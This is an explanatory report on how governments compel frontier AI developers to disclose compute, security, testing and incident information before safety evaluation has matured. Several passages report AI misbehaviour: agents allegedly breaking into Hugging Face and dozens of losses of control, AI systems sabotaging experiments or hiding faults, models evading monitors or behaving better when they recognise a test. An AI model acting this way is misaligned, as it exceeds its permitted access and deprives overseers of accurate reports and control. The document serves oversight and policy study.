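# Compulsory disclosure by frontier AI developers before safety testing has matured

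## What information-gathering powers are, and why they can come before technical standards

An information-gathering power is a legal authority to require a company to report or publish information, answer questions or open its records, but not to dictate how it builds its product. Tax offices and food inspectors have long used such powers. Since October 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have applied them to frontier developers, the companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

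Governments required frontier AI developers to disclose information before anyone had agreed how to measure what their models can do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, described a "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation". It still recommended policies that generate evidence, under the motto "trust but verify", rather than concluding that government should wait.

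### The basic terms

A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad body of data so that it can serve many different tasks, such as the model behind a general chatbot. European legislators call this a general-purpose AI model. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. Since capability is hard to measure, lawmakers have mostly identified frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, written in FLOP. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the statute in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

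President Joe Biden had used the same figure two years earlier in Executive Order 14110, which also covered very large computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that capacity, a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run below their theoretical peak and take longer.

Compute is a poor guide to danger, since a developer may be able to build a more capable model with the same amount of it next year. It is useful because the developer can estimate it before training starts. Bommasani and colleagues call compute thresholds "often imperfect but necessary".

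A training run is the computation in which a developer passes data through a model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns inputs into outputs. When California counts the operations used to train a model, it includes later rounds of training, such as fine-tuning on narrower data. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so officials who ask about training runs usually ask about security as well.

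An evaluation is a test meant to show what a model can do, or tends to do, in a given area of risk. Testers may set a model a hundred virology problems and count the right answers, or place it in a simulated computer network and see how far it breaks in. In a red-team test, they try to provoke dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Two competent teams can report different figures for the same model because results also depend on how many attempts the testers allow, what software tools they give the model, how skilled they are, and whether they have switched off the safeguards that make it refuse.

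In a mature evaluation science, different testers get the same result from the same test, the test measures what it is meant to measure, and there are agreed pass marks. The roadside breath test for alcohol meets these conditions. Two police officers get the same reading, the reading tracks how much the driver has drunk, and the legislature has set a limit. A virology exam for a model might give the same score every time but reveal little about whether a beginner using the model could grow a virus in a laboratory. Even a good laboratory trial would not determine how much help from the model is too much.

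Developers describe their evaluations in two kinds of document. A safety framework, called a frontier AI framework in California's SB 53, is published by the developer and explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk across its models. A model report accompanies a single new model and describes its tests and safeguards. Companies often call this report a system card, and SB 53 calls it a transparency report. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could lead to more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evades control.

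### Four powers, in rising order of force

Periodic reporting to an agency is the mildest of these powers. Officials write the questions, the company answers on a schedule, and the answers usually stay confidential. Section 4.2 of Biden's executive order (Federal Register, 2023) is an early example. It directed the Commerce Department to require developers to report, on an ongoing basis, their current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and red-team results. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a Commerce Department agency, surveyed developers in 2024. An agency that relies on such reports learns only what it thinks to ask about, and it has to trust the company's answers.

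A duty to publish lets people outside that office, including rivals, researchers, journalists and the company's own staff, check the company's answer against what they know. The company still chooses most of the wording, but it can be penalized for a false statement. California's attorney general may seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

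A company that must report incidents cannot choose when to disclose them. California allows 15 days and New York allows 72 hours. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, puts the start of the 72 hours at the point where the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In both states the limit falls to 24 hours if the developer finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Whether a report is made therefore depends largely on how the law defines an incident and whether the company notices one. In New York, a malfunction or a wrong answer does not automatically count.

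Investigation goes furthest, because the authority can ask follow-up questions and demand the original documents. The Defense Production Act, the 1950 federal law on which Biden based his reporting order, grants this power. Under the U.S. Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, the president may demand reports, inspect records and premises, issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony. If a company defies a court order to comply, the court can punish it, and wilful refusal can bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. Congress requires officials to define the scope and purpose of an inquiry first, to make sure that no federal agency already holds adequate data, and generally to keep confidential material secret.

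A California case illustrates the difference in force. In October 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a binding order to hand over documents or answers, after the company's AI agents broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July. He sued on 16 November. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that the company admitted to his office more than 80 losses of control during testing, a higher number than it had disclosed publicly. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

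New York's law is a borderline case of an information-gathering power because it enforces disclosure with a ban. From 1 January 2027, no large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement, as set out in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, and an official can check whether it is on file without testing any model.

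Voluntary arrangements fall outside the definition, however much information they produce. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline. A compulsory power is meant to close that gap, since the company with the most to hide also has the strongest reason to decline.

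### A limit needs an agreed test, a question does not

Suppose a legislature forbids the release of any model above risk level X, and defines X as serious help to a layperson who wants to make a biological weapon. The developer gives 20 volunteers the model and another 20 only a search engine, and asks all of them to plan a laboratory procedure. Twelve succeed with the model and ten without. The regulator then hires its own testers, who allow more time and provide better software, and in their trial seventeen succeed with the model and nine without. Nobody can tell whether the model is above X until someone settles which trial counts and how wide the gap must be. Until then, the developer can dispute any ban in court, and the regulator has no standard to cite.

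Suppose the law requires developers to report what they tested and what they found. A developer reports a trial with 40 volunteers and gives the dates, the task, and the success counts of twelve and ten. An inspector can check each of those statements against the company's records, whatever anyone thinks of the trial. Officials can require this report without first agreeing on a better trial. If they find this one too small or too short, they can say so and ask for more.

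The timetable in Executive Order 14110 reflected this reasoning. The Commerce Department had 90 days to impose the reporting duty, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had 270 days to produce guidelines on red-team tests, so reporting could begin about six months before the guidelines were due. Until the guidelines were ready, companies were to hand over the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication.

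By comparison, the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 could not fully start without a test of cyber capability. The review applies to "covered frontier models", a class that depends on how capable a model is in cyber operations. The order did not define the class, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in July 2026. The government needed a way to measure cyber capability before it could tell which models were covered, and Trump gave his agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process.

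State politics moved in the same direction. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a full shutdown capability and adopt safety protocols before training began. Its successor, SB 53, passed without those requirements. In June 2025, the New York legislature passed a bill that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, prohibited the release of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", which is a rule of the "no model above X" type. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the act closer to California's, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The main requirements in National Law Review's guide are publications, filings and incident reports, and they do not include such a ban. Lobbying and fear of driving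 companies away may explain these changes as much as any doubt about tests.

Requiring disclosure without a technical standard has drawbacks. If one developer reports 60 per cent on its own test and another reports 40 per cent on a different one, an official cannot use those results to rank the two models. A developer that ran no test can truthfully report that it has no results. Critics of SB 53 also consider its paperwork unduly burdensome, and the deadlines already differ from state to state. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would originally have barred states from adding their own duties. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that one of the bill's two sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed in November 2026 to let stricter state laws stand. She was still reworking the bill as of 1 December, according to *November 2026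 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

After three years of mandates, secrecy makes it hard to tell what governments have learned from them. Federal law protects much of what companies submit under the Defense Production Act, and California exempts its confidential reports from public-records requests. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives those reports, need not produce its first anonymised summary of incidents before 1 January 2027. Whether a report can be better than the test behind it depends on what the report contains. A test score has every weakness of the test, but the same report may also include the date of a training run or the fact of a break-in, which do not depend on any test.

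### The mandates by date

The dates below are when each duty began or will begin, except that Executive Order 14110 is listed by the date it was signed. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, declared incident reporting mandatory for all AI companies. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) relays an Axios report that the task force's statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. Illinois' SB 315 resembles the California and New York laws but adds independent audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

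| Date | Mandate | Powers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | United States: Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 | Periodic reports | Rescinded on 20 January 2025 |
| 2024 | United States: BIS survey under the Defense Production Act | Reports to an agency | Past |
| August 2025 | European Union: AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Reports to an agency, publication, incident reports, investigation | In force |
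| January 2026 | California: SB 53 | Periodic reports, publication, incident reports within 15 days | In force |
| 9 October 2026 (date of the Axios report) | United States: Super Intelligence Force statement | Incident reports | No penalty stated when announced |
| October 2026 | California: attorney general's subpoena to OpenAI | Investigation | Lawsuit pending since 16 November |
| 1 January 2027 | New York: RAISE Act | Registration, periodic reports, publication, incident reports within 72 hours | Enacted; registration open |
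| Start of 2027 | Illinois: SB 315 | Publication, incident reports, independent audits | Enacted; not yet in effect |

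## Theory: which facts can be reported without mature tests

A government can ask a developer a question now, however immature safety testing is, if two competent auditors working separately from the same company records would give the same answer. If the auditors would still disagree after reading all the records, officials should treat the company's answer as an opinion.

Auditors may disagree because they read a word in the question differently, which the agency can resolve by writing a definition. They may also agree on every word and figure but draw different conclusions about danger, and then only better tests will help. Agreement is also a limited standard, because two auditors will agree on a false figure if the company falsified the ledger they both read, and they may agree on a figure that is useless.

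### Compute, chips and model weights

Developers can report training compute with almost no difficulty, even without mature tests, because they already need the figure to reserve chips and pay for electricity. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, add that the figure is easy to calculate and that an outsider, such as the company renting out the chips, can confirm it without learning the developer's secrets. An auditor can also calculate it in two ways and compare the results.

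One route starts from the size of the model and its training data. Developers cut text into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. When the model predicts a token, each of its parameters (roughly, its weights) takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each of them. The usual estimate is therefore:

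training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is a little over a third of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but well over the 10^25 FLOP above which the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

The other method starts from the hardware. This example uses 100,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that developers have used widely for training. Each can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision, which stores each number in 16 binary digits. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another, so the example assumes that they reach 40 per cent of this peak. Ninety days is about 7.78 million seconds.

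100,000 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 × (7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

This run crosses the threshold on the thirtieth day and ends at three times that level. Two auditors might well disagree about the 40 per cent figure, but the developer has to report whether the total is 2.7 × 10^26 (at 35 per cent) or 3.5 × 10^26 (at 45 per cent). The run would stay under the threshold only if the figure were below 13 per cent.

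Compute is harder to report when a model is close to the threshold. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that there is no standard way to count it, but they think the details matter little while the compute behind the largest models grows about fourfold each year, since developers soon far exceed any threshold. But a developer just below the threshold still has a reason to choose the method that keeps it there. Suppose its main training run (pre-training) takes 9 × 10^25 operations, and later fine-tuning adds 14 per cent, for a total of 1.03 × 10^26. That percentage is the largest that Heim and Koessler had found in 2024, apart from a small robotics model. They would count only pre-training, which leaves the model below the threshold, while California also counts fine-tuning, which puts it above. The EU's lawmakers suggest adding the compute used to generate artificial training data. The formula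 can also overestimate compute, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the 400-billion-parameter model uses 40 billion at a time, the true figure is a tenth of the first estimate.

Officials can't convert a count of chips into computing power without deciding how to measure the chips' speed. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2024) that would have made companies report any computing cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second and fast enough links between its machines. The number of H100s needed to exceed that threshold depends on the precision, because the chip works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. It also depends on whether the auditor includes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, which doubles the advertised speed again.

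| Method of counting | Peak of one H100, in trillion operations per second | H100s needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, each multiply-and-add counted as one operation | 495 | about 202,000 |
| 16-bit, each multiply-and-add counted as two | 989 | about 101,000 |
| 8-bit, counted as two | 1,979 | about 50,500 |
| 8-bit, counted as two, with sparsity | 3,958 | about 25,300 |

BIS ruled out the first and last rows by excluding sparsity and counting a multiply-and-add as two operations. It did not specify a precision, though one more phrase in the rule would have done so. The owner of 70,000 H100s would therefore have had to report under one of the two remaining readings but not the other. The proposed text refers to operations "for AI training", but this does not settle which precision applies, because developers can do some of their training at 8 bits.

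Ownership of model weights depends mostly on contracts, so two auditors should agree on it. Possession is harder to define. If a cloud company stores an encrypted copy that it cannot read, a lawyer may say that the company possesses the weights, and a security engineer may disagree. An agency can avoid the argument by asking for a list of every place where a copy is stored and everyone who holds a decryption key.

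### Access, tests and staff time

Developers also keep records of their practices. Login records show who opened the weights, test logs show which evaluations ran and when, and payrolls and contracts show who did the work and for how long. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what a developer could report. For tests of biological risk, this includes the size of the test team, the testers' skills, and how they adapted the model or gave it specialist software. For cybersecurity, it includes the locations of data centres and the controls on access to them.

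Such records let officials compare one model with the next. If eight biologists spent three weeks testing a version of one model that lacked its usual refusals, but only four days testing its successor, the company's reports will show the reduction.

Whether a company reports a fact or a judgement depends largely on how officials word the question. If they ask whether its access controls are adequate, they are asking for a judgement, and most companies will say yes. They can get a number by asking how many people logged in to a system that holds the weights in the past quarter. A company's written policy may also differ from its practice. If the policy lists 40 authorised staff but a shared password lets in 200, an auditor who reads only the policy will report 40.

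### Thefts and unauthorised actions

Events can leave traces in a developer's logs. If an intruder copies model weights, the logs may record which account the intruder used, when, and how much data left the network. The logs may also record an AI agent, a model that acts on a computer by itself, connecting to a server that its operators had put off limits. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report break-ins, leaks of weights, and near misses, which are events that could have done harm but did not. They point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection with more than 2,000 reports when they wrote, covers only tangible harm from systems already in use. Events inside a developer's network seldom reach such a collection unless the developer discloses them.

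Auditors are likely to disagree about how to describe an event. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose counting the times an AI system tried to subvert the developer's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding a fault. They warn that an apparent attempt may result from an ambiguous instruction or a lack of skill, and that a model's written reasoning can misrepresent why it acted. Two auditors could agree that an agent deleted a file at 14:02 but disagree about whether that was sabotage. A report is safer if it states the deletion first and the interpretation separately.

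A more serious problem with incident counts is that developers can log only the incidents they notice. If one developer monitors every action of its agents and finds 40 unauthorised ones, while another checks a random 5 per cent and finds three, the second will report fewer incidents even though its sample suggests a total of about 60. An AI system that tries to evade detection widens the gap between recorded and actual incidents. Officials who collect incident counts therefore also need to know how much of the activity each company monitored, which auditors can check.

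### Internal use and AI-led research

Outsiders know least about how a developer uses its models internally. The developer can easily report the basic facts: which unreleased models its staff are using, since when, and what the models may do without a person's approval. Officials have a particular reason to ask about use in AI research, because if AI systems take over much of that work, progress could speed up while fewer people understand or check what the company is doing. Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, measure this change poorly because they mostly cover software engineering and leave out the practical obstacles of real work.

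They propose 14 measures. Six of them show how far the auditors' agreement would stretch.

| What the developer would report | Main record | What could divide two auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Compute as a share of research spending | Accounts | How to price chips that the company owns |
| Division of compute between activities | Logs of computing jobs | How to class a job that serves both research and a product |
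| Actions that AI systems may take without approval | Permission settings | Which actions are important enough to list |
| Number of researchers in each team | Staff records | Who counts as a researcher |
| AI involvement in high-stakes decisions | Staff survey | How crucial the AI's contribution was |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Monitoring logs | Intent, and whatever the monitors missed |

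A definition would settle most disputes in the first four rows, but not in the last two. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps with figures combined across the industry. They name four promising measures for it: the two on compute, the survey on decisions and the count of subversion attempts. An accountant could check the compute figures, but the other two measures depend on someone's judgement.

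Even the better figures need interpretation. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on compute and $2 billion on researchers in one year, then $12 billion and $2.4 billion in the next. An auditor could confirm that compute rose from 75 to 83 per cent of the total, but the cause would remain unclear. AI systems may be doing work that people used to do, or the company may simply have paid for a larger training run. Headcounts are also ambiguous, because good AI tools may make researchers more valuable to the company, which then hires more of them until no tasks are left for people. Chan and colleagues therefore want officials to read several measures together. In this example, the division of compute would show whether the extra money went on training or on running models inside the company.

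Some popular figures cannot be checked because they lack a clear definition. Alphabet has said that AI generates 50 per cent of new code at Google. An engineer may accept a suggestion from the AI, rewrite half of it and ask the AI to tidy up the result, and two auditors could count those lines differently. The makers of Cursor, a programming tool, have proposed a standard way to label AI-generated code, which would make the figure checkable.

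### Test results and judgements of risk

Two auditors can confirm from the logs that a model solved 42 of 100 problems but still disagree about what the score means. The problems may have leaked into the training data, which makes the model look more capable than it is. The model may also have recognised the test and behaved better than usual, which Chan and colleagues describe as increasingly common among frontier models. Once a model solves every problem, the score shows only that the test was too easy. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which had reached the ceiling of all the company's own cyber evaluations.

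The conclusions companies draw from such scores have even less support. Whether a model "does not meaningfully help" would-be attackers depends on how skilled they are, how many there are, and what they could find elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain advanced AI, acknowledges that researchers have only begun to work out such threat models and that benchmarks often miss important capabilities. More company records would not make two auditors agree on these points, and the same weakness underlies later disputes between developers and outside testers.

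Proposals for reporting do not always separate checkable facts from judgements. Kolt and colleagues sort information mainly by who should receive it. Details of training would go only to governments, while information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers. This is a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but it puts safety incidents in the same group as evidence that a model seeks power or plans far ahead. An agency that copied the list onto one form would receive facts and opinions with nothing to distinguish them. Officials can still ask for a risk judgement if they also ask for the test conditions, because the judgement has some value as a record of what the company believed and when.

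### Why collect such facts early

The developer knows more than the state and gains little by sharing. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) examines this imbalance across US regulation. Tobacco companies knew that cigarettes were dangerous, and chemical firms knew that vinyl chloride was, decades before the government did. When David Kessler, then head of the Food and Drug Administration, wanted to know whether manufacturers added nicotine to cigarettes, his agency's chemists repeated their tests hundreds of times and found nothing of use. He got far better information from within the industry. Similarly, an outside laboratory can put thousands of questions to a released AI model and still not learn how many chips the developer used or what systems it is running internally.

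Coglianese and colleagues model an industry's silence toward its regulator as a game. In their simplest case, two firms both do best if neither talks, but if one talks, the other is better off talking too. As long as each expects the other to keep quiet, the regulator learns nothing. Firms are more likely to talk when their stakes differ. A firm that can control a hazard cheaply may tell the regulator about it, because a strict rule would cost its rival more. By the same reasoning, a developer that guards its weights well might welcome questions about security, while one that guards them badly would not. A reporting duty that binds every developer requires both to disclose.

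Coglianese and colleagues put limited trust in compulsory disclosure. An agency has to know what to ask for, a firm can resist or evade the demand, and a firm that complies will rarely offer more than exactly what was requested. They prefer a cooperative source who answers follow-up questions. Narrow answers are less of a problem for facts that two auditors can settle, such as how many H100s a firm operates, because a literal answer is still complete. A narrow answer to whether a model is dangerous is close to worthless.

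Before any of the present mandates existed, Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) that governments should start monitoring early. They predicted that without public measurement the information gap would widen and that surprised legislators would respond with "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". They wanted governments to repeat the same measurements, because a change over time often shows more than a single reading. They also thought that inputs such as computing costs and dataset size could sometimes give an earlier warning than test scores.

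Whittlestone and Clark expected officials to study published research and products on the market. They did not propose compulsory disclosure, and they expressly rejected privileged access to companies' internal information. In 2021 an official could estimate the compute behind many leading systems from the developers' own papers. OpenAI withheld that information when it released GPT-4 in 2023, and by 2025 Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity in key areas" across the industry. Whittlestone and Clark's reasons for measuring early still hold, but developers no longer publish some of the information they meant to rely on.

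Kolt and colleagues give an example of lawmakers working with too little information. The early drafts of the EU AI Act did not deal with foundation models at all, and lawmakers had to add them later. Several years of records would also help with narrower choices. If a legislature decides in 2028 to require a minimum amount of testing before release, it will want to know how many staff hours developers spent testing their last ten models. No one can reliably collect that figure later if the companies did not keep logs. *The Closing Window* argues more starkly that, without reporting, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. It calls for mandatory reports on capabilities, incidents and stocks of hardware. Hardware is the easiest of these for an auditor to check, and capabilities are the hardest.

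Another reason to begin with inputs and practices is that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may discourage some developers from testing rigorously, as Kolt and colleagues warn. Coglianese and colleagues describe the same problem in other industries, where a firm may prefer not to learn of a hazard that it would then have to fix. A developer that skips a test has no bad result to report, but it still knows roughly how many chips it used to train the model. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting companies from legal liability for what they report, which would weaken the temptation to avoid testing. Figures on staff time would also help, since they would reveal a company that had stopped looking for hazards.

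### When compute stops tracking risk

Training compute is the easiest fact to verify, but it may be becoming a less reliable indicator of capability as developers learn to do more with less computation. If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, a result that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, and a developer could match it while staying well below the threshold. Work on a model after pre-training can also improve it as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, according to estimates that Heim and Koessler cite. Even at the bottom of that range, the model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations would perform like one trained with 1.8 × 10^26.

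Heim and Koessler expected the link between training compute and capability to loosen gradually, but a more recent case suggests that this was optimistic. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was newer and more capable. According to Epoch, OpenAI got a better return from further training of a smaller model than it would have got from another very large pre-training run. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, so the drop may have been temporary.

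Training compute is an imperfect measure of capability, which matters more when a law uses compute to decide who must report than when compute is just one of the facts reported. If a law requires reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a capable model trained with less is exempt from every reporting requirement. Heim and Koessler intend the threshold only to pick out models for a closer look, and they suggest combining it with capability tests or the number of users. Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to provide for replacing the metric as well as changing the number. A law could also apply the duty to the company, as New York's partly does through its revenue test, so that a large developer's smaller models are still covered.

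A compute figure is still useful in a report even if it no longer tracks capability. An official who saw that a developer's best model had needed less compute than its previous one would learn that the developer's methods had improved sharply, and could ask how. The objection also applies less to the number of chips a company owns than to the size of any one training run, because the same cluster can pre-train a model, refine it afterwards, or run thousands of copies of it on internal research, and the chip count covers all three.

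### An agency that cannot read its own files

The other serious objection is that governments may be unable to use or protect what developers disclose. According to Kolt and colleagues, a government body needs the technical competence to draw conclusions from the information it receives, the security to protect it and the authority to act on it, and governments have yet to develop this combination. An agency without it may collect figures it cannot use and gain a false sense of control. It may also become a target, since a list of where every developer keeps its model weights would be valuable to a thief.

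Facts that auditors can verify reduce this difficulty but do not remove it. Someone with ordinary training in accounting and computing can check an invoice for chips against a data centre's logs, but it takes a specialist to see that the agency should ask about a shift of a third of the company's compute from training to internal use. Whittlestone and Clark argue that governments develop such specialists by doing the measuring themselves. That is plausible, but it assumes that the agency can hire and keep them, and staffing has been a weak point.

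Before tests mature, an agency can at least keep its records useful by asking for raw facts rather than calculated ones. If it collects only computing power in operations per second, and switches from 16-bit to 8-bit figures in the third year, every H100 cluster will appear to double in power even though the hardware hasn't changed. A specialist who joins five years later can recalculate the whole series if the agency has recorded the type of chip, the number of chips and the dates of use.

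## Official records: what the 2024 federal survey asked and what officials say it returned

In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent frontier developers a compulsory survey about their most powerful AI models. Nine months later the Commerce Department, which oversees BIS, confirmed that companies had submitted reports but did not disclose their contents. Official records show what the government asked and which law it relied on, but not whether the reports were accurate or whether anyone in government made a different decision after reading them.

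### The law behind the survey

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War. Its best-known powers let the president put military orders ahead of civilian ones and allocate scarce materials. BIS used a milder part of the Act, section 4555 in title 50 of the U.S. Code, which since 1950 has let the president collect whatever information is "necessary or appropriate" to enforce or administer the Act. In 2003 Congress added a sentence confirming that this authority includes studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS carries out many such studies. It explained in the Federal Register that in most of its surveys it asks companies about matters such as employment, supply chains, production and research.

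Under section 4555, a company can have its information kept confidential just by asking. Officials may then publish it only if the president finds that keeping it secret would harm the national defence. An official who wilfully leaks it faces the same maximum penalty as a company that wilfully refuses to answer. This protection makes it easier for a developer to tell the government where its data centres are, but it prevents outsiders from comparing the answer with what they know.

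### What Biden's order asked for

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 applied this power to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these partly as models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Examples include helping non-experts make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. With that definition alone, officials would have needed a test for dangerous capabilities to tell who had to report.

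Biden set thresholds based on computing power, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own. The Federal Register gives a general threshold of 10^26 operations and one a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. A large computing cluster counted only if its machines were in a single data centre and exchanged data at more than 100 gigabits per second.

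The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *The AI Executive Order* that the order did not explicitly limit reporting to dual-use foundation models, although all the required disclosures were about such models. The firm thought the drafters had probably assumed that any model above a threshold would fit the definition. It also cited a *Time* report in which an administration official said the threshold was meant to exclude existing models and cover the next generation. The general threshold was about 318 times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model.

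The order required developers to report the results of red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). That guidance did not exist yet, so until it was issued, developers had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" in certain areas of risk.

Under this clause, the federal mandate relied on the developer's own tests. The order named the subjects, such as biological weapons and self-replication, but let each company decide whether to test at all, how many trials to run, and how skilled the testers should be. In January 2024 Carrier Management, an insurance trade publication, reported that the companies had committed to a set of test categories but did not yet have to meet a common standard.

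The temporary clause may have applied for as long as the order was in force. NIST released *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* on 26 July 2024, the 270-day deadline set by Biden's order, but only as an initial public draft. NIST (2025), a January 2025 copy of the agency's web page, still lists it as a draft. Unless a draft counts as guidance, every red-team result the government received under the order came from a test the developer had designed itself.

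### The pilot survey and the quarterly rule

BIS issued the survey on 26 January 2024, two days before its deadline, to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, as the White House reviewed progress on the order, its special adviser on AI, Ben Buchanan, told a reporter that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The survey could not achieve that by itself, because BIS's power to collect information let it demand a developer's test results but not delay a release, and BIS had no agreed standard for judging the results.

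In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting system. Its announcement, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), called the January questionnaire a "pilot survey". The proposed rule would have replaced that single questionnaire with quarterly reporting.

A company would first email BIS to say whether it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or acquiring a large computing cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to resubmit incomplete answers and seven days to answer any request for clarification. A company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

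The six-month look-ahead would have given officials early notice of most large training runs, because companies reserve chips and electricity well in advance. But a run planned at short notice could have ended before the developer had to answer questions about it. For example, a developer might have sent its notification on 15 April, decided a week later to start a large run on 1 May, and finished on 1 August. Its next notification would have been due on 15 July. If BIS had sent its questions the next day, the answers would not have been due until mid-August, two weeks after training ended.

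BIS also changed several of the order's terms.

| Subject | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Same threshold, but in a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, links above 100 gigabits per second, one data centre | More than 10^20 operations per second, links above 300 gigabits per second, no single-site condition |
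| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter, with plans for the next six months |
| Red-team results | Tests based on NIST guidance, or the company's own tests until it existed | "Relevant" tests, with no mention of NIST guidance |
| Other information | Not listed | Anything else on safety, reliability or risks to national security |

Biden's order had treated reliance on the developer's own tests as a stopgap. BIS left the NIST guidance out of the red-team item in its list of topics, so under the permanent rule a developer could have kept reporting tests of its own design indefinitely. The list was a minimum, though, so the agency could still have asked about NIST's methods in its detailed questions.

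The last item in the table also goes beyond the order. BIS presented it as a requirement of section 4.2, but the order's list for model developers ends with red-team results and the related safety measures. The addition would have been useful because BIS could have used the broader wording to ask about incidents such as a theft of weights, which the order did not expressly cover. It would also have let a company that wanted to resist a question argue that BIS had exceeded its instructions.

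BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the new respondents would together spend 5,000 hours a year on their reports. Divided among 15 companies, this is about 333 hours each, or roughly two working weeks for one employee every quarter. The rule covered American companies and anyone located in the United States, so a foreign developer with no presence there would not have had to report.

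Some commenters on the proposal wanted more than the developer's own account. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, asked for a voluntary channel through which individual employees and third parties could report to the government, and a larger role for outside evaluators. Through that channel, an employee who knew that a company had cut a test short could have told BIS, which would otherwise have had only the company's version.

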